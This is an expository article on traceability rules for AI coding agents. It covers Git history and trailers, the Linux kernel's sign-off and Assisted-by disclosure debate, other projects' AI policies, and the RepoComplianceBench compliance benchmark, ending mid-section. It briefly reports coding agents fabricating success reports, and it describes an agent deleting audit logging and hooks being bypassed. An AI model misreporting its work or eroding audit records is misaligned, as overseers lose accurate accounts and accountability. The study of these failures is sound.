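# Traceability and Audit-Trail Rules for AI Coding Agents

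## What traceability rules ask of a coding agent

Traceability rules for AI coding agents are instructions or technical requirements to create, preserve or attach a record of where a software change came from and how it was made. A coding agent is an AI system that carries out programming tasks by reading a repository (the shared folder that holds a project's source code and its history), editing files and running commands. Examples include Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and GitHub Copilot.

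A run usually begins with a request in ordinary language. The agent searches the repository, reads the files that seem relevant, edits some of them, runs the tests, reads the error messages and edits again. At the end it often writes the commit message and opens a pull request, where other people review the change before it joins the main code. The developer who typed the request may see only the finished edits and a short summary. The next session normally starts without memory of this one, so anyone who asks six months later why the agent chose a solution depends on the records the run left.

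People wanted such records long before coding agents existed. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes a configuration-management definition of traceability as the degree to which each element of a software product "establishes its reason for existing", and adds that organisations approximate this with ticket keys, build numbers and consistent identifiers. Industry standards for cars, medical devices and aircraft require code to be traceable to requirements. Teams in these industries mostly keep the links outside the code, in spreadsheets or planning tools such as Jira, and *ReqToCode* (2026) describes how these links usually become outdated as the code changes. AI-assisted development makes this problem worse.

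### Three kinds of rule

Many teams keep their standing instructions to agents in a rule file, a text file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that the tool loads at the start of a session. Traceability rules, whether written there or enforced elsewhere, come in three kinds.

Some rules ask the agent to keep the **execution trail**, a record of the prompts, tool calls, commands, outputs and edits in a task. A team might write "Save the full session transcript, failed commands included, and link it from the pull request", or "Do not shorten or tidy the session log". Stricter rules specify what the record must contain. For every step, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists the actor, the inputs, the intended action, the tool request and response, the resulting state, the outcome of any check and the final status; a retry must also identify the attempt it repeats. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus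 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logging rejected plans too. It also recommends that agent developers build the logging, that deploying organisations protect the logs against tampering, and that, where several agents work together, the operator of the coordinating layer keep their trails coherent.

The agent's closing summary is a poor substitute for any of this, because it can claim "All tests pass" without showing the output of the test run. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites a collection of incidents, drawn from GitHub issues, in which the operational failures of coding agents include fabricated success reports.

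**Do not break the audit chain.** The audit chain is the linked records, from request to released software, that let a later reader reconstruct who changed what, why and with whose approval. Rules that protect it are mostly prohibitions. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (Mohsenimofidi, Galster and colleagues, 2026) quotes one from its collection of AGENTS.md files, "Never commit directly to the main branch". A direct commit bypasses the pull request and its record of approval. Two other realistic rules would be "Do not force-push a branch after review has begun" and "Do not remove or rename audit log events". How much the chain should cover is debatable. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) calls for user requests, retrieved data, intermediate reasoning, tool calls, validation results, human approval and final actions to be recoverable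 in one sequence. It notes that vehicle software already falls under such end-to-end requirements, while power systems, robotics and communication networks have no equivalent.

**Include trace metadata.** Trace metadata are fields attached to a change that point to its origin, such as a ticket number, a session identifier, the name of the tool or the human approver. One AGENTS.md file reproduced in *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) requires pull requests to include a summary and linked issues. A more demanding team might write "End every commit message with the ticket number and the session identifier". Projects disagree about naming the AI tool. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) collected the policies of popular open-source projects and found that the Python project calls disclosure "appreciated, while not required", whereas the project behind the Requests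 library tells contributors that they "must remove any LLM co-author tags". An agent that adds a co-author tag by default will therefore sometimes break the local rule.

### The making of the code and the logging inside it

"Preserve the audit trail" is ambiguous because software projects have two audit trails. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) covered both by defining an audit trail as a traceable log of steps in a system's operation and potentially in its design and testing.

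The version history, ticket system and session logs record how developers and agents made the code. The audit logging inside the product is itself code, and it records events while the product runs. When a clerk issues a refund, for example, a line in the refund function records the clerk, the amount and the time. An agent adds to the development record as it works, and it can also rewrite or delete the product's audit logging with an ordinary edit. Legal duties such as the EU AI Act's requirement that high-risk systems log events automatically concern the running product.

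*When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (2026) describes a project that documented its development and also built an audit log into the product. The developers used AI assistance to build a grading tool, and on the first day they wrote down an imagined user, a lecturer who must be able to defend her grades. They turned her need into a constraint that the tool must never accept an AI-suggested score by itself. From that constraint they wrote a user story with acceptance criteria, then a prompt with a test specification, then a test. The chain leads to a logging feature that records every accepted or overridden score with the AI's score, the teacher's score, a comment and a timestamp, and keeps earlier decisions in order. A reader can trace this feature back to the lecturer's need for it, which makes its accidental removal easier to notice.

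### How Git stores history

Nearly all the rules above assume the use of Git, the version-control system that most software projects use. A Git commit stores the state of the project's files, along with an author, dates, a message and the hash of the previous commit, called the parent hash. A hash is a long number that Git computes from all this content. Because each commit includes its parent's hash, altering an old commit changes its hash and the hash of every commit after it. Git history is therefore tamper-evident to anyone who has kept a copy of an earlier hash, but it is not tamper-proof, since anyone with sufficient access can still rewrite it.

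A trailer is a line of the form "Key: value" at the end of a commit message, readable by people and programs. The Linux kernel's sign-off tags are the classic example. Git does not check whether a trailer is true, so *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), which looks for signs of AI in security fixes, treats a well-formed co-author trailer that names a known agent as declared participation. A missing trailer is even weaker evidence of whether an agent took part. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) searched for agent-assisted commits in messages, account names and pull requests, and the pull requests yielded 331 commits, 24% more than the other two traces had found alone.

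Several everyday commands rewrite history:

- A *rebase* reapplies commits on top of a different parent, so that they get new hashes.
- A *squash* folds several commits into one.
- A *force push* replaces the server's version of a branch with the local one, even where that drops commits from the branch.

Developers use all of them for tidiness and usually mean no harm. *Git notes*, by contrast, attach text to an existing commit without changing its hash, which makes them attractive for adding information later. But Git does not share notes by default when developers exchange commits, and after a rebase the notes stay with the old commits unless someone has configured Git to copy them.

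### A refund change from ticket to build

Take an invented shop. Ticket PAY-318 asks that refunds above 500 euros need a second approver. A developer hands the ticket to a coding agent, which changes the refund function in three commits: one adds a test, one adds the check, one repairs a mistake. The last carries this message, in which the trailer keys are the team's own:

```
Require a second approver for refunds over 500 euros

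Ticket: PAY-318
Agent-Session: 7f3c
Agent-Tool: Claude Code
```

| Step | Record | What links it to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket | The request, the requester, the finance manager's consent | The number PAY-318 |
| Prompt | The developer's wording of the task | Quotes the ticket number |
| Agent session | Transcript 7f3c: files read, commands, failed tests, edits | Contains the prompt and the hashes of the new commits |
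| Commit | Three commits on a branch | Parent hashes; trailers for ticket and session |
| Review | Pull request, comments, the approver's account | The hash of the last commit the approver saw |
| Build | Build number, test results, a fingerprint of the finished program | The hash of the merged commit |

An auditor reads the table from the bottom. She traces the program running in the shop to its build, the build to its commit, and the commit to its review, session and ticket. The prompt is the record most likely to be missing because, as Mohsenimofidi and colleagues note, developers rarely keep prompts once the tool has produced its output.

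Suppose the agent squashes the three commits before the merge and writes a new one-line message. The code is identical, but the merged commit has a new hash. The transcript and the approval both refer to old commits that are no longer on any branch, and the trailers were lost with the old messages. Git may eventually delete the old commits too. The auditor can still compare the contents, but she now has to argue that the approver saw the same code. Many projects squash every pull request by policy and lose little traceability, because they copy the trailers and the pull-request number into the new message.

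If a commit has no ticket number, nothing links it to the request behind it. The hashes and approval are still intact, so the auditor can learn what changed and who approved it, but not why the shop wanted it. Someone may find the ticket by date and wording, and *ReqToCode* mentions research that uses language models to reconstruct such links, but a reconstructed link is an inference. Adding the number to the old commit message would change that commit's hash and all later ones. A Git note would leave the hashes unchanged, but it would be a statement made after the fact.

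In the last variant, the agent keeps all three commits, writes perfect trailers and saves its transcript. But while restructuring the refund function, it deletes the line that writes each refund to the shop's audit log. The tests pass because none of them covers that line, and the reviewer misses the deletion while checking the new approval step. The record of how the code was made is complete, including the deletion, but after release the shop no longer records which clerk refunded what. Restoring the line in a later commit won't recover the weeks of refund events that were never logged.

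### Where a rule can take hold

A traceability rule can be applied through the agent's instruction text, a hook, a server gate or the platform's own recording. These mechanisms differ in who controls the check, and therefore in what they can guarantee. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) makes a related distinction between files that guide the agent, records that support a later audit, and gates where a project decides whether a contribution has met its conditions.

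*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* points out that a rule file is prose, which an agent may or may not act on, so it cannot guarantee compliance. It does shift behaviour, though. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that after one repository's rule file prescribed four-space indentation, violations in AI-written lines fell from 60.8% to 11.0%. In a second repository they fell from 20.2% to 7.6%. Two cases cannot establish that the rule caused the drop, and indentation is about the easiest rule to follow. In *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) followed 160 varied rules, using a language model to judge compliance. Average compliance rose from 49.1% before a rule was added or revised to 72.1% afterwards, which still leaves more than a quarter of cases in breach. They also cite work by McMillan and colleagues in which agents obeyed rules less the more code they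 had already generated in a session. This is a problem for trace metadata, which agents tend to write last.

A hook is a script that runs automatically at a set moment, such as before a command or a commit, and can block that action. It applies the same rule every time, for example by rejecting any commit without a ticket number. A hook can also copy the transcript to a safe place, so the record does not depend on the agent saving it. However, cloning a Git repository does not copy its local hooks, and a single option on the commit command skips the hooks that check the commit message. A hook therefore guarantees its check only where somebody has installed it and the agent cannot bypass or edit it.

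An agent cannot bypass a gate on the server unless its account has the right to change the settings. Every change must pass the gate before merge or release, so the gate can guarantee that each merged change has a ticket number and an approval, but not that the ticket number is the right one. *Models as Governed Interfaces for AI-Native MBSE* (2026), a systems engineering proposal that blocks faulty entries to a design model in much the same way, acknowledges that its gate excludes entries that lack the required structure but lets through rubber-stamped reviews, coordinated falsification and misused signing keys. The paper also notes that traceability schemes have historically failed because the work of supplying the data falls on people who don't benefit from it. Agents can reduce that work by filling in the fields themselves, but the gate then relies on metadata written by the same system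 it is meant to check.

The platform's own records avoid that circularity because the agent does not write them and so cannot omit or embellish entries. A hosting service records which account pushed which commit and when, and a vendor that runs agents on its own servers can log each session from outside the model. However, these records cover only events that pass through the platform, last only as long as the operator keeps them, and require trust in the operator. An account name also does not show whether a person or an agent was using the account. *From Traceability to Justifiability* considers a setting in which agents write most of the code and humans only decide whether to promote it. In that setting, the only records are those the platform produces as a by-product of its operation.

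In the refund example, a gate can catch the missing ticket number, and a ban on force pushes can protect commits once they are on the server. Catching the deleted log call requires a test that issues a refund and checks for the log entry, or a reviewer who notices the deletion. None of the four places provides either by itself.

### How often rule files contain such rules

Nobody seems to have counted them directly. Three large studies have sorted the contents of rule files, and none has a category for traceability.

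Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues collected 2,303 files from 1,925 repositories and labeled a sample of 332 by hand, using 16 categories. Testing was the most common category, appearing in 75.9% of files, while security appeared in 14.8%. Rules about commits and linked issues fall under "Development Process" (65.1%), which also covers branching, code checks and the rest of the workflow. The study's appendix places headings about logging under "Debugging" (25.3%), so a rule to protect audit events may well have been grouped with tips for verbose error output.

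Cai and colleagues counted 7,310 individual rules from 83 projects and sorted them into 5 primary and 25 secondary categories. Their percentages are shares of all rules and look much smaller for that reason alone. "Workflow Conventions" holds 9.29%, "Version Control" 2.15% and "Logging Standards" 0.79%. The version control example covers the length and layout of commit messages, and the logging example requires entries that are useful "for operations or debugging". Neither concerns origin or accountability. The 99 developers they surveyed rated the importance of logging rules 3.65 out of 5, the second-lowest score of the 25 categories. These low figures may be partly due to the sample, since almost half of the 83 projects have a single contributor, who has little need to prove who approved what.

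*Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering* (Díaz, Pérez and Gil-Borrás, 2026), a repository-mining study, compares the rule files of 150 repositories with a framework of practices for teams that work with agents. The practice closest to traceability is "evidence-based acceptance". The framework's description of it mentions audit links, but the definition the coders applied omits them and requires tests, checklists, output from automated checks or screenshots. Between 53.3% and 90.0% of the repositories met that definition, depending on their popularity. Far fewer, 10.0% to 26.7%, had files that recorded a decision with its reasons or pointed to such a record. These shares cover only repositories with a rule file, which Díaz and colleagues estimate at 16.2% of the 116,211 with agent activity.

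Traceability rules appear to be either rare or scattered among instructions about workflow. The first two studies based their categories on what they found in the files, so a frequent theme would probably have had its own category, though the lack of one doesn't prove that the rules are absent.

A newer census, *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), comes closer because it breaks down the rules on commits and pull requests, using labels assigned by a language model. Among files with rules on pull-request descriptions, the most common requirement is a test plan (27.2%), followed by use of the project's template and linked issues. Among those with rules on commit messages, 36.7% require Conventional Commits, a format in which the type of change, such as "fix", is compulsory but a ticket reference is not. Disclosure of AI use is better documented, but in AI policies. *We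 Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* found that 137 of 281 such policies (48.8%) require contributors to disclose AI use, 131 give no guidance and 13 state that disclosure is not required. These policies address human contributors, and an agent will see one only if it opens the document or its instructions direct it there.

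## The Linux kernel's sign-off and AI disclosure tags

The Linux kernel's AI policy addresses AI tools as well as the people who use them. *[PATCH v2] docs*, the December 2025 proposal for this policy, included a README notice that any AI coding assistant "MUST read and follow" the new document before contributing. The policy builds on a much older custom of named people vouching for every change.

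### The certificate and the chain of sign-offs

Kernel developers email most changes as patches to a mailing list and to the maintainers of the relevant part of the kernel, called a subsystem. Each patch must end with the line "Signed-off-by: Name <address>". The project introduced this requirement in 2004, after the company SCO claimed that Linux contained its Unix code.

A contributor who adds the line certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a short text that many other projects have since adopted. The DCO covers three situations: the contributor wrote the change, wholly or in part, and has the right to submit it under the project's licence; the change builds on earlier work whose licence permits the submission; or the contributor received the change from somebody who certified the same things and is passing it on unaltered. In every case, the contributor accepts that the project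 will keep a public record of the contribution and the sign-off indefinitely.

A maintainer who takes the patch adds another sign-off below the first. The kernel's guide to submitting patches, part of which appears in Gilbert (2025), in *[RFC PATCH] docs*, asks that these lines follow the patch's real route to Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, and that the first name be that of the main author. A patch from July 2026, which changed the AI policy itself, carried these lines (addresses and one long identifier shortened):

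```
Signed-off-by: Christian Brauner
Reviewed-by: Lorenzo Stoakes
Reviewed-by: Jeff Layton
Reviewed-by: Jori Koolstra
Message-ID: <20260701-work-coding-assistants-...>
Signed-off-by: Jonathan Corbet
```

Brauner wrote the patch, three people reviewed it, and Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, put it on a branch. The Message-ID identifies Brauner's email containing the patch, so anyone who reads the commit years later can find the discussion in the public archive.

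A sign-off is plain text with no cryptographic signature. Git has an option that adds the line automatically, using the name configured on the developer's machine. An agent that uses this option produces a line identical to one the developer typed herself, even if she has never read the patch.

### What the policy asks of AI tools

The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* states that "AI agents MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags" because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). The human submitter must review all AI-generated code, ensure it complies with the licensing rules, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility for the contribution. No program can verify from the Signed-off-by line that the submitter met these requirements.

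The ban on agent sign-offs also explains why the kernel needed a new tag for AI. It already had "Co-developed-by" for joint authors, but a co-developer must sign off too. Kees Cook pointed out in the discussion of Gilbert's proposal that a model listed in this way would appear to have certified something that it "can't and hasn't acknowledged". The Assisted-by tag discloses help without certifying anything. Its original pattern, followed by the document's own example, was:

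```
Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION [TOOL1] [TOOL2]
Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse
```

The optional entries at the end are for specialised analysis tools, such as Coccinelle, which finds and rewrites patterns in C code, and sparse, which looks for certain programming errors. Contributors should not list everyday tools such as compilers and editors. The tag's stated purpose is to help "track the evolving role of AI in the development process", which is a reason for collecting statistics. The statement does not mention easier review or legal protection, and this omission mattered later.

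The wording on the disclosure tag is also softer than many reports suggested. Contributions "should include" the tag, in lower case, whereas agents are barred from adding sign-offs by a capitalised MUST NOT. Hackaday's *New Linux Kernel Rules Put The Onus On Humans* (2026) reported that AI use "has to be declared". In technical standards, "should" usually marks a recommendation that people may set aside for good reason. The kernel document does not define the word, though, and kernel developers called the tag a requirement when they argued about removing it. The README notice adds to the confusion by referring to "essential requirements" on attribution. A person who is unsure can ask a maintainer, but an agent that takes the text literally could leave out the tag without breaking a rule.

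Kernel maintainers agreed at their annual summit in late 2025 that people must answer for patches, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome and that contributors should disclose their tools. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that Sasha Levin promised to write this down but did not commit to enforcing it. Torvalds merged the resulting document on 10 February 2026, in time for version 7.0, according to the *History log of /linux/Documentation/process/coding-assistants.rst*.

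A month later, Levin (2026), in *[PATCH v2] checkpatch*, proposed a change to checkpatch, a script that developers run on a patch before sending it. The script would warn when an Assisted-by line lacks the agent name and model version, but not when the line is missing altogether.

### From a model name to "LLM"

On 1 July 2026 Brauner proposed a shorter tag:

```
Assisted-by: LLM coccinelle sparse
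```

Brauner objected to naming specific models because it amounts to "free advertising to proprietary software companies" and adds little useful information. In the first version of his patch, he argued that without the names, reviewers would still know to look carefully and would lose only "this slew of metadata" (Brauner, in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*). Theodore Ts'o, another long-standing kernel developer, added the practical objection that some developers use unreleased products whose names are not public (quoted in a mailing list reply by Carvalho Chehab, 2026).

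Corbet hesitated to apply the change because he did not think setting such a policy was his role. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, therefore reposted it on 22 July and asked whether there was a consensus. The change was accepted, and Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, list the removal of model names among recent policy changes. Levin's format check, as he wrote it in March, would treat the new tag as malformed, since "LLM" contains no colon.

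The short tag may not last long either. On 8 October 2026 the Maintainers Summit, an invitation-only meeting of roughly 30 kernel developers, agreed in Prague to drop the requirement, and Levin posted a patch the next day to delete it from the documentation. LinuxStans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) describes the decision and the argument after it. Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) called the removal certain to proceed, but on 16 October the patch was still unmerged, so the written policy still required the tag. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) gave "Assisted-by: LLM" as the current form. The ban on agent sign-offs was not in dispute.

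### Why the tag failed as a signal

The simplest argument against the tag was that most people left it out. LWN, a news site that covers kernel development, counted 18,533 changesets in the 7.3 development cycle up to the seventh release candidate, of which 1,884 (about 10%) carried an Assisted-by tag. Dave Airlie, who maintains the graphics subsystem, guessed at the summit that about 90% of contributors now use LLMs. Some contributors had never read the rule, according to LinuxStans, and others did not disclose their LLM use, partly because they feared a backlash.

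A reviewer could learn little from a missing tag. If half of all patches had involved a model and every tag was truthful, 44% of the untagged patches would still be AI-assisted. If Airlie's guess about people also held for patches, the figure would be 89%. A tag is still good evidence of AI use, since few people would claim AI help they did not have. Once most patches involve a model, it makes sense to label the exceptions. Thomas Gleixner half-jokingly proposed a "Not-assisted-by" tag instead, and Arnd Bergmann said he would find it handy for deciding whom to spend time helping.

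The 10% figure is also an imperfect measure of honesty. When Corbet recirculated the patch, he mentioned that at least one maintainer was stripping Assisted-by tags before applying patches, and he asked whether the shorter form would end the practice. Because LWN counted only the tags that reached the kernel's history, a contributor who disclosed AI use to this maintainer looks the same in the count as one who concealed it. Nobody has published how many tags were removed this way. The maintainer may well have objected to the brand names, in which case "LLM" would have been acceptable, but someone further along the chain can still easily remove trace metadata that the contributor supplied correctly.

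Jeff Layton had already proposed deleting the requirement in July. Pinchart (2026), in a reply on the list, quotes his three reasons: contributors did not follow it consistently, it advertised proprietary products, and nobody had made clear why the project wanted the data. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's most senior maintainers, opposed him. He wanted the project to get people to follow the rule and did not care which name they put in the tag. In his exchange with Layton (2026), he wrote that he wanted only the "signal" that someone had used an LLM, so that he could review the patch accordingly. He also wrote in that thread that the tag was already useful for many patches in his subsystems. By October he too supported removal, according to Linuxiac.

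At the summit, Corbet said that the project should either enforce the rule or drop it. Laurent Pinchart, who founded the company Ideas on Board, disagreed. He argued that people can learn from a written policy what the project expects, and that the policy still has value if a few people break it. Maintainers have long rejected patches from contributors who disregard the rules. Pinchart also feared that without a rule, submitters would object whenever a maintainer asked about AI.

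This is a good argument for having some rule, but a weaker one for this particular tag, because a maintainer who cannot tell that a tag is missing cannot reject the patch for lacking it. Torvalds did not answer the argument directly. He attributed Pinchart's position to personal hang-ups and wrote that he expects people to understand what they are doing, whatever tools they use. Pinchart had made a broader objection in July, writing in a reply to David Hildenbrand (2026) that generative AI has no possible ethical use in free and open-source development today, but his point about expectations does not depend on that view.

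### How long the information should last

Much of the disagreement was about whether anyone needs the information after a patch is merged. Brauner (2026), replying on the list, doubted that it was much use even in review and called it "completely irrelevant" in the Git logs. Hildenbrand agreed about the logs but was happy to see the information in a cover letter.

A cover letter is the introductory email that a developer sends with a series of patches. Git does not store it. For a single patch, developers can put comments below a line of three dashes, and Git discards this text when a maintainer applies the patch. In July 2025, Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested using the cover letter for AI disclosure, with an optional standard footer that would be searchable in the mailing-list archive. Layton similarly argued in the July 2026 thread that a cover letter leaves room for far more nuance than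 a tag (quoted in Pinchart, 2026). The October summit reached the same conclusion. According to the LWN report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), maintainers still want to know how a patch came about, but they want to read it in the cover letter.

Torvalds gave an example of such a disclosure that same week. In the description of an experimental patch series, he explained that Claude Code, an LLM coding assistant, had written the code and test programs, done the review and produced the first draft of the text under his direction. This is much more informative than "Assisted-by: LLM", but disclosures in cover letters are harder to count, and someone starting from a commit has to find the right email. The Message-ID line makes this possible if the maintainer has kept it, but the reader also needs an email archive, because the repository doesn't contain the disclosure.

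David Gilbert had set out the case for a permanent record in July 2025. His proposal was stricter than the policy that the kernel later adopted. The tag was "Generated-by", the use of a tool "shall be disclosed" whenever it had produced a substantial part of the patch, and contributors were to include the prompt where possible. When Cook asked what automation or tracking would ever use such a tag, Gilbert listed several uses:

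- People who worry about the copyright status of AI output could find the patches concerned.
- If one tool often omitted a certain kind of check, developers could track down the patches it had helped to write.
- Projects that ban AI-generated code might want to import code from the kernel, and they would need to know what they were importing.

The second use has the strongest engineering case. Knowing which model produced a bug could help developers find others like it. The July change removed this option, because a search for "LLM" returns every tagged patch from every model. With only a tenth of patches tagged, the search would have been badly incomplete anyway.

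The LPAR blog argues that removing the tags will hide which defects came from AI and undermine the GPL, the licence that obliges companies to share their changes when they distribute Linux. It cites guidance by the US Copyright Office that applicants may claim copyright in the human-written parts of a work and should identify the parts that AI generated. If no one can identify those parts, the blog concludes, no one can claim copyright in the kernel, and the licence becomes unenforceable. The guidance concerns what applicants write on a registration form, so it falls well short of establishing that conclusion, and the post concedes that the case law is unsettled. An Assisted-by tag would also be poor evidence of human authorship, since it covers a whole commit and does not show which lines were written by a human or a machine. Tools such as Agent Trace and git-ai try to record authorship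 in that detail.

### Recording how the model helped

Several people in the July discussion cared less about which model a contributor had used than about what it had done. Pinchart, as quoted in a reply by Stoakes (2026), would have supported a tag such as "LLM # generate some test cases". He believed that most people in the thread considered this the most important information. Ryabitsev had already tried a compact version in one of his own projects:

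```
Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]
```

He found it easy to teach an agent to write these notes and suggested putting the instruction in AGENTS.md. The agent is present throughout the session, so it can list its contributions more easily than a developer remembering them afterwards. But because the note is the agent's own account of its work, the developer still has to check it before she sends the patch, ideally against the session transcript.

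Brauner did not see how the kernel could apply such a scheme consistently or who would enforce it, and he preferred to let individual subsystems set their own rules. Hildenbrand was wary of tags that differ between subsystems and wanted either one very simple rule for the whole kernel or none.

Any such scheme also has to define what counts as assistance. Levin had raised this in 2025 with the example of Clippy, a Rust code checker that prints a warning with a corrected line of code. He asked whether a developer who copies the correction should credit the tool, and whether the answer changes if the tool applies the correction itself. Autocompletion raises the same problem, since it can finish a variable name or write a whole function from a comment. Steven Rostedt's rule of thumb was to credit a tool for the kind of help that would earn another developer credit. This is sensible advice for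 people, although they will apply it differently, but an agent would need a more precise rule.

### Kubernetes, systemd and the surveys

Other projects separate disclosure from attribution more sharply than the kernel does. Kubernetes, which manages software running across many machines, requires contributors to disclose AI assistance but forbids them to list AI as a co-author or to use "assisted-by" or "co-developed" trailers for it. Pinchart (2026) quoted LWN's summary of this policy in the kernel debate and also preferred to keep disclosure outside the commit history.

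The policy of systemd, which starts and manages services on most Linux systems, treats AI tools like traditional text-processing tools. Brauner, who had introduced the policy, posted its text to the list, and Maiolino (2026) quotes it in his reply and finds it very reasonable. Contributors must own their change, be able to explain it, and do the thinking before they use a tool for the "grunt work". AI tools cannot be authors or co-authors, and nobody may credit them in a way that suggests ownership. A "Co-authored-by" line naming an agent would clearly violate this rule. Whether an "Assisted-by" line would is debatable, because help does not necessarily imply ownership. The quoted passage does not require contributors to disclose their use of AI tools.

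| Project | Disclosure of AI use | AI trailer in the commit |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel, July 2026 text | Contributors "should" disclose | `Assisted-by: LLM` |
| Linux kernel, as agreed in October | Maintainers want to know, preferably from the cover letter | No longer requested |
| Kubernetes | Required | Forbidden |
| systemd | No duty in the quoted policy | No credit that suggests ownership |
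| Apache Kafka | Requested in the commit | `Co-Authored-By`, `Generated-by` or similar |
| Nextcloud server | Required in the pull request | `Assisted-by` on every commit with AI-assisted content |

An agent therefore has to read the local rule before it commits, and RepoComplianceBench tests whether agents follow such rules.

In two surveys by overlapping teams, about half of the AI policies found required disclosure. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined 1,000 popular GitHub repositories, found 118 AI policies and classified 60 (51%) as requiring disclosure. The larger survey by Hora and colleagues extended the first to 2,000 repositories and 36 other well-known projects and organisations, and found that 48.8% of 281 policies required disclosure. The second survey drew on a wider sample and also searched agents' configuration files, so the small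 difference does not show a decline.

The kernel's "should" is not unusual, since some policies classified as requiring disclosure are also weakly worded. The first survey lists the Electron project as an example of required disclosure, but its policy says "We encourage disclosure". Hora and Robbes also found policies that ask for disclosure only when AI use was "significant", "substantial" or "meaningful", without defining the threshold.

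The larger survey also recorded where disclosures must go. Policies named a location 105 times: the pull-request description in 68 cases, the commit message in 28, and issues or comments in nine. At most 28 of the 281 policies, about a tenth, therefore ask for a disclosure in the Git history. Pull-request descriptions are stored on the hosting platform, so a copy of the repository does not include them unless someone puts the text into a commit message. Nextcloud is unusual in asking for disclosure in both the pull-request description and the commit message, and its policy gives "full traceability at the commit level" as the reason for the commit trailer.

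The most common content was a description of how the contributor used AI (56 of 122 mentions), followed by the agent's name (40) and the extent of use (16). Only nine mentions concerned the model version, which the kernel's original tag included. The preference for describing AI use over naming a product is therefore common well beyond the kernel.

### What disclosure does for a reviewer

Projects often justify disclosure by saying it helps reviewers. According to the policy of ESLint, a JavaScript code checker, disclosure lets maintainers understand the context and "perform appropriate reviews". Within the kernel, the most concrete evidence came from Rostedt, who learned from an LWN article in 2025 that a patch he had received had been written entirely by an AI system. He wrote in the discussion of Gilbert's proposal that if he had known, he would have examined the patch more thoroughly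 and found a very minor mistake.

His account shows that a disclosure can change what a reviewer does, but it is a single case and rests on his own judgement in hindsight. A closer look might have found a small mistake in a human-written patch too. Reviewers have limited time, so extra attention for tagged patches leaves less for the others. That is a good use of time if tagged patches contain more errors. But when most untagged patches also involve a model, the extra scrutiny goes mainly to the contributors who followed the rule.

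This gives contributors a reason not to disclose AI use. Torvalds thought that many people were ashamed to admit using AI and worried that a mandatory tag might scare them away from the tools. Among the surveyed projects, Electron has a policy that disclosure is "not used to police tool usage". Deno, which runs JavaScript programs, promises no penalty for using AI but rejects pull requests when its maintainers suspect undisclosed use. Deno's rule gives people a motive to disclose, provided the maintainers can recognise AI-written code. Hildenbrand thought that irresponsible use was still easy to spot in the kernel, but careful use is presumably much harder to detect.

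Automated review further weakens the case for a simple yes-or-no tag. The kernel project now uses a bot called Sashiko for code review, and in August 2026 kernel developer Jakub Kicinski announced a budget to run several advanced models on each patch. Hackaday reports that the same models also help write and edit commit messages. If every patch goes through this process, contributors no longer need a tag to trigger the extra check, and almost every patch will have had some LLM assistance by the time it is merged.

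A description of the model's role is still useful even then. If the model only translated the commit message, the reviewer can treat the code like any other. If it wrote both the code and the tests, she has reason to trust a passing test less, because the same misunderstanding may be in both. She could learn this from Ryabitsev's three words in brackets or from a sentence in the cover letter.

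## RepoComplianceBench: whether agents follow disclosure rules

A project that requires disclosure can still receive undisclosed AI code, because the agent preparing a change may never read the rule. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) measured how often this happens. Their benchmark, RepoComplianceBench, published in July 2026, gives coding agents real bugs from open-source repositories and checks whether the agents follow each project's rules on AI contributions while fixing them.

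### How the benchmark works

Yang and colleagues started from the written AI policies of 102 open-source communities, in which they identified 455 separate rules. They tested four types:

- **Refuse:** the project does not accept AI contributions, so the agent should decline.
- **Disclose:** the contribution must state that an AI system helped.
- **Verify:** the contributor must run certain checks before submitting.
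- **Handoff:** a step such as opening the pull request is reserved for a person.

A repository can spread these rules over several files. In llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, the refusal and handoff rules are in AGENTS.md. The disclosure and verification rules are in the contributing guidelines and the pull-request template, where a human contributor would normally look.

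Yang and colleagues started with about 16,200 recently closed issues. They kept only simple, self-contained bugs from repositories that already contained the exact text of the rule before the maintainers fixed the bug. This left 106 issues from 49 repositories. Each agent received the repository with only the history from before the fix, since it could otherwise have found the real fix with one Git command. The agent had to deliver commits and a pull-request description, which began as a copy of the project's template.

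The agents worked under four conditions. In the unaided condition, they received the repository as it was. In the reminder condition, AGENTS.md contained one extra sentence saying that AI-assisted contributions must comply with the repository's policy. In the quotation condition, AGENTS.md quoted the rule word for word. The feedback condition continued an unaided run that had broken the rule. The agent received one message in the same session, which named the violated clause and asked it to correct its submission.

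### Why a wrong vendor name is a violation

A program first discards runs that crashed and runs where the agent found the published fix. A language model then judges the rest from the code changes, commits, commands, messages and pull-request description. It answers a short list of fixed questions with yes, no or uncertain, and must cite evidence for every answer. An uncertain answer counts as a failure. Two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand to calibrate the judge, and a later random audit found no errors in its decisions.

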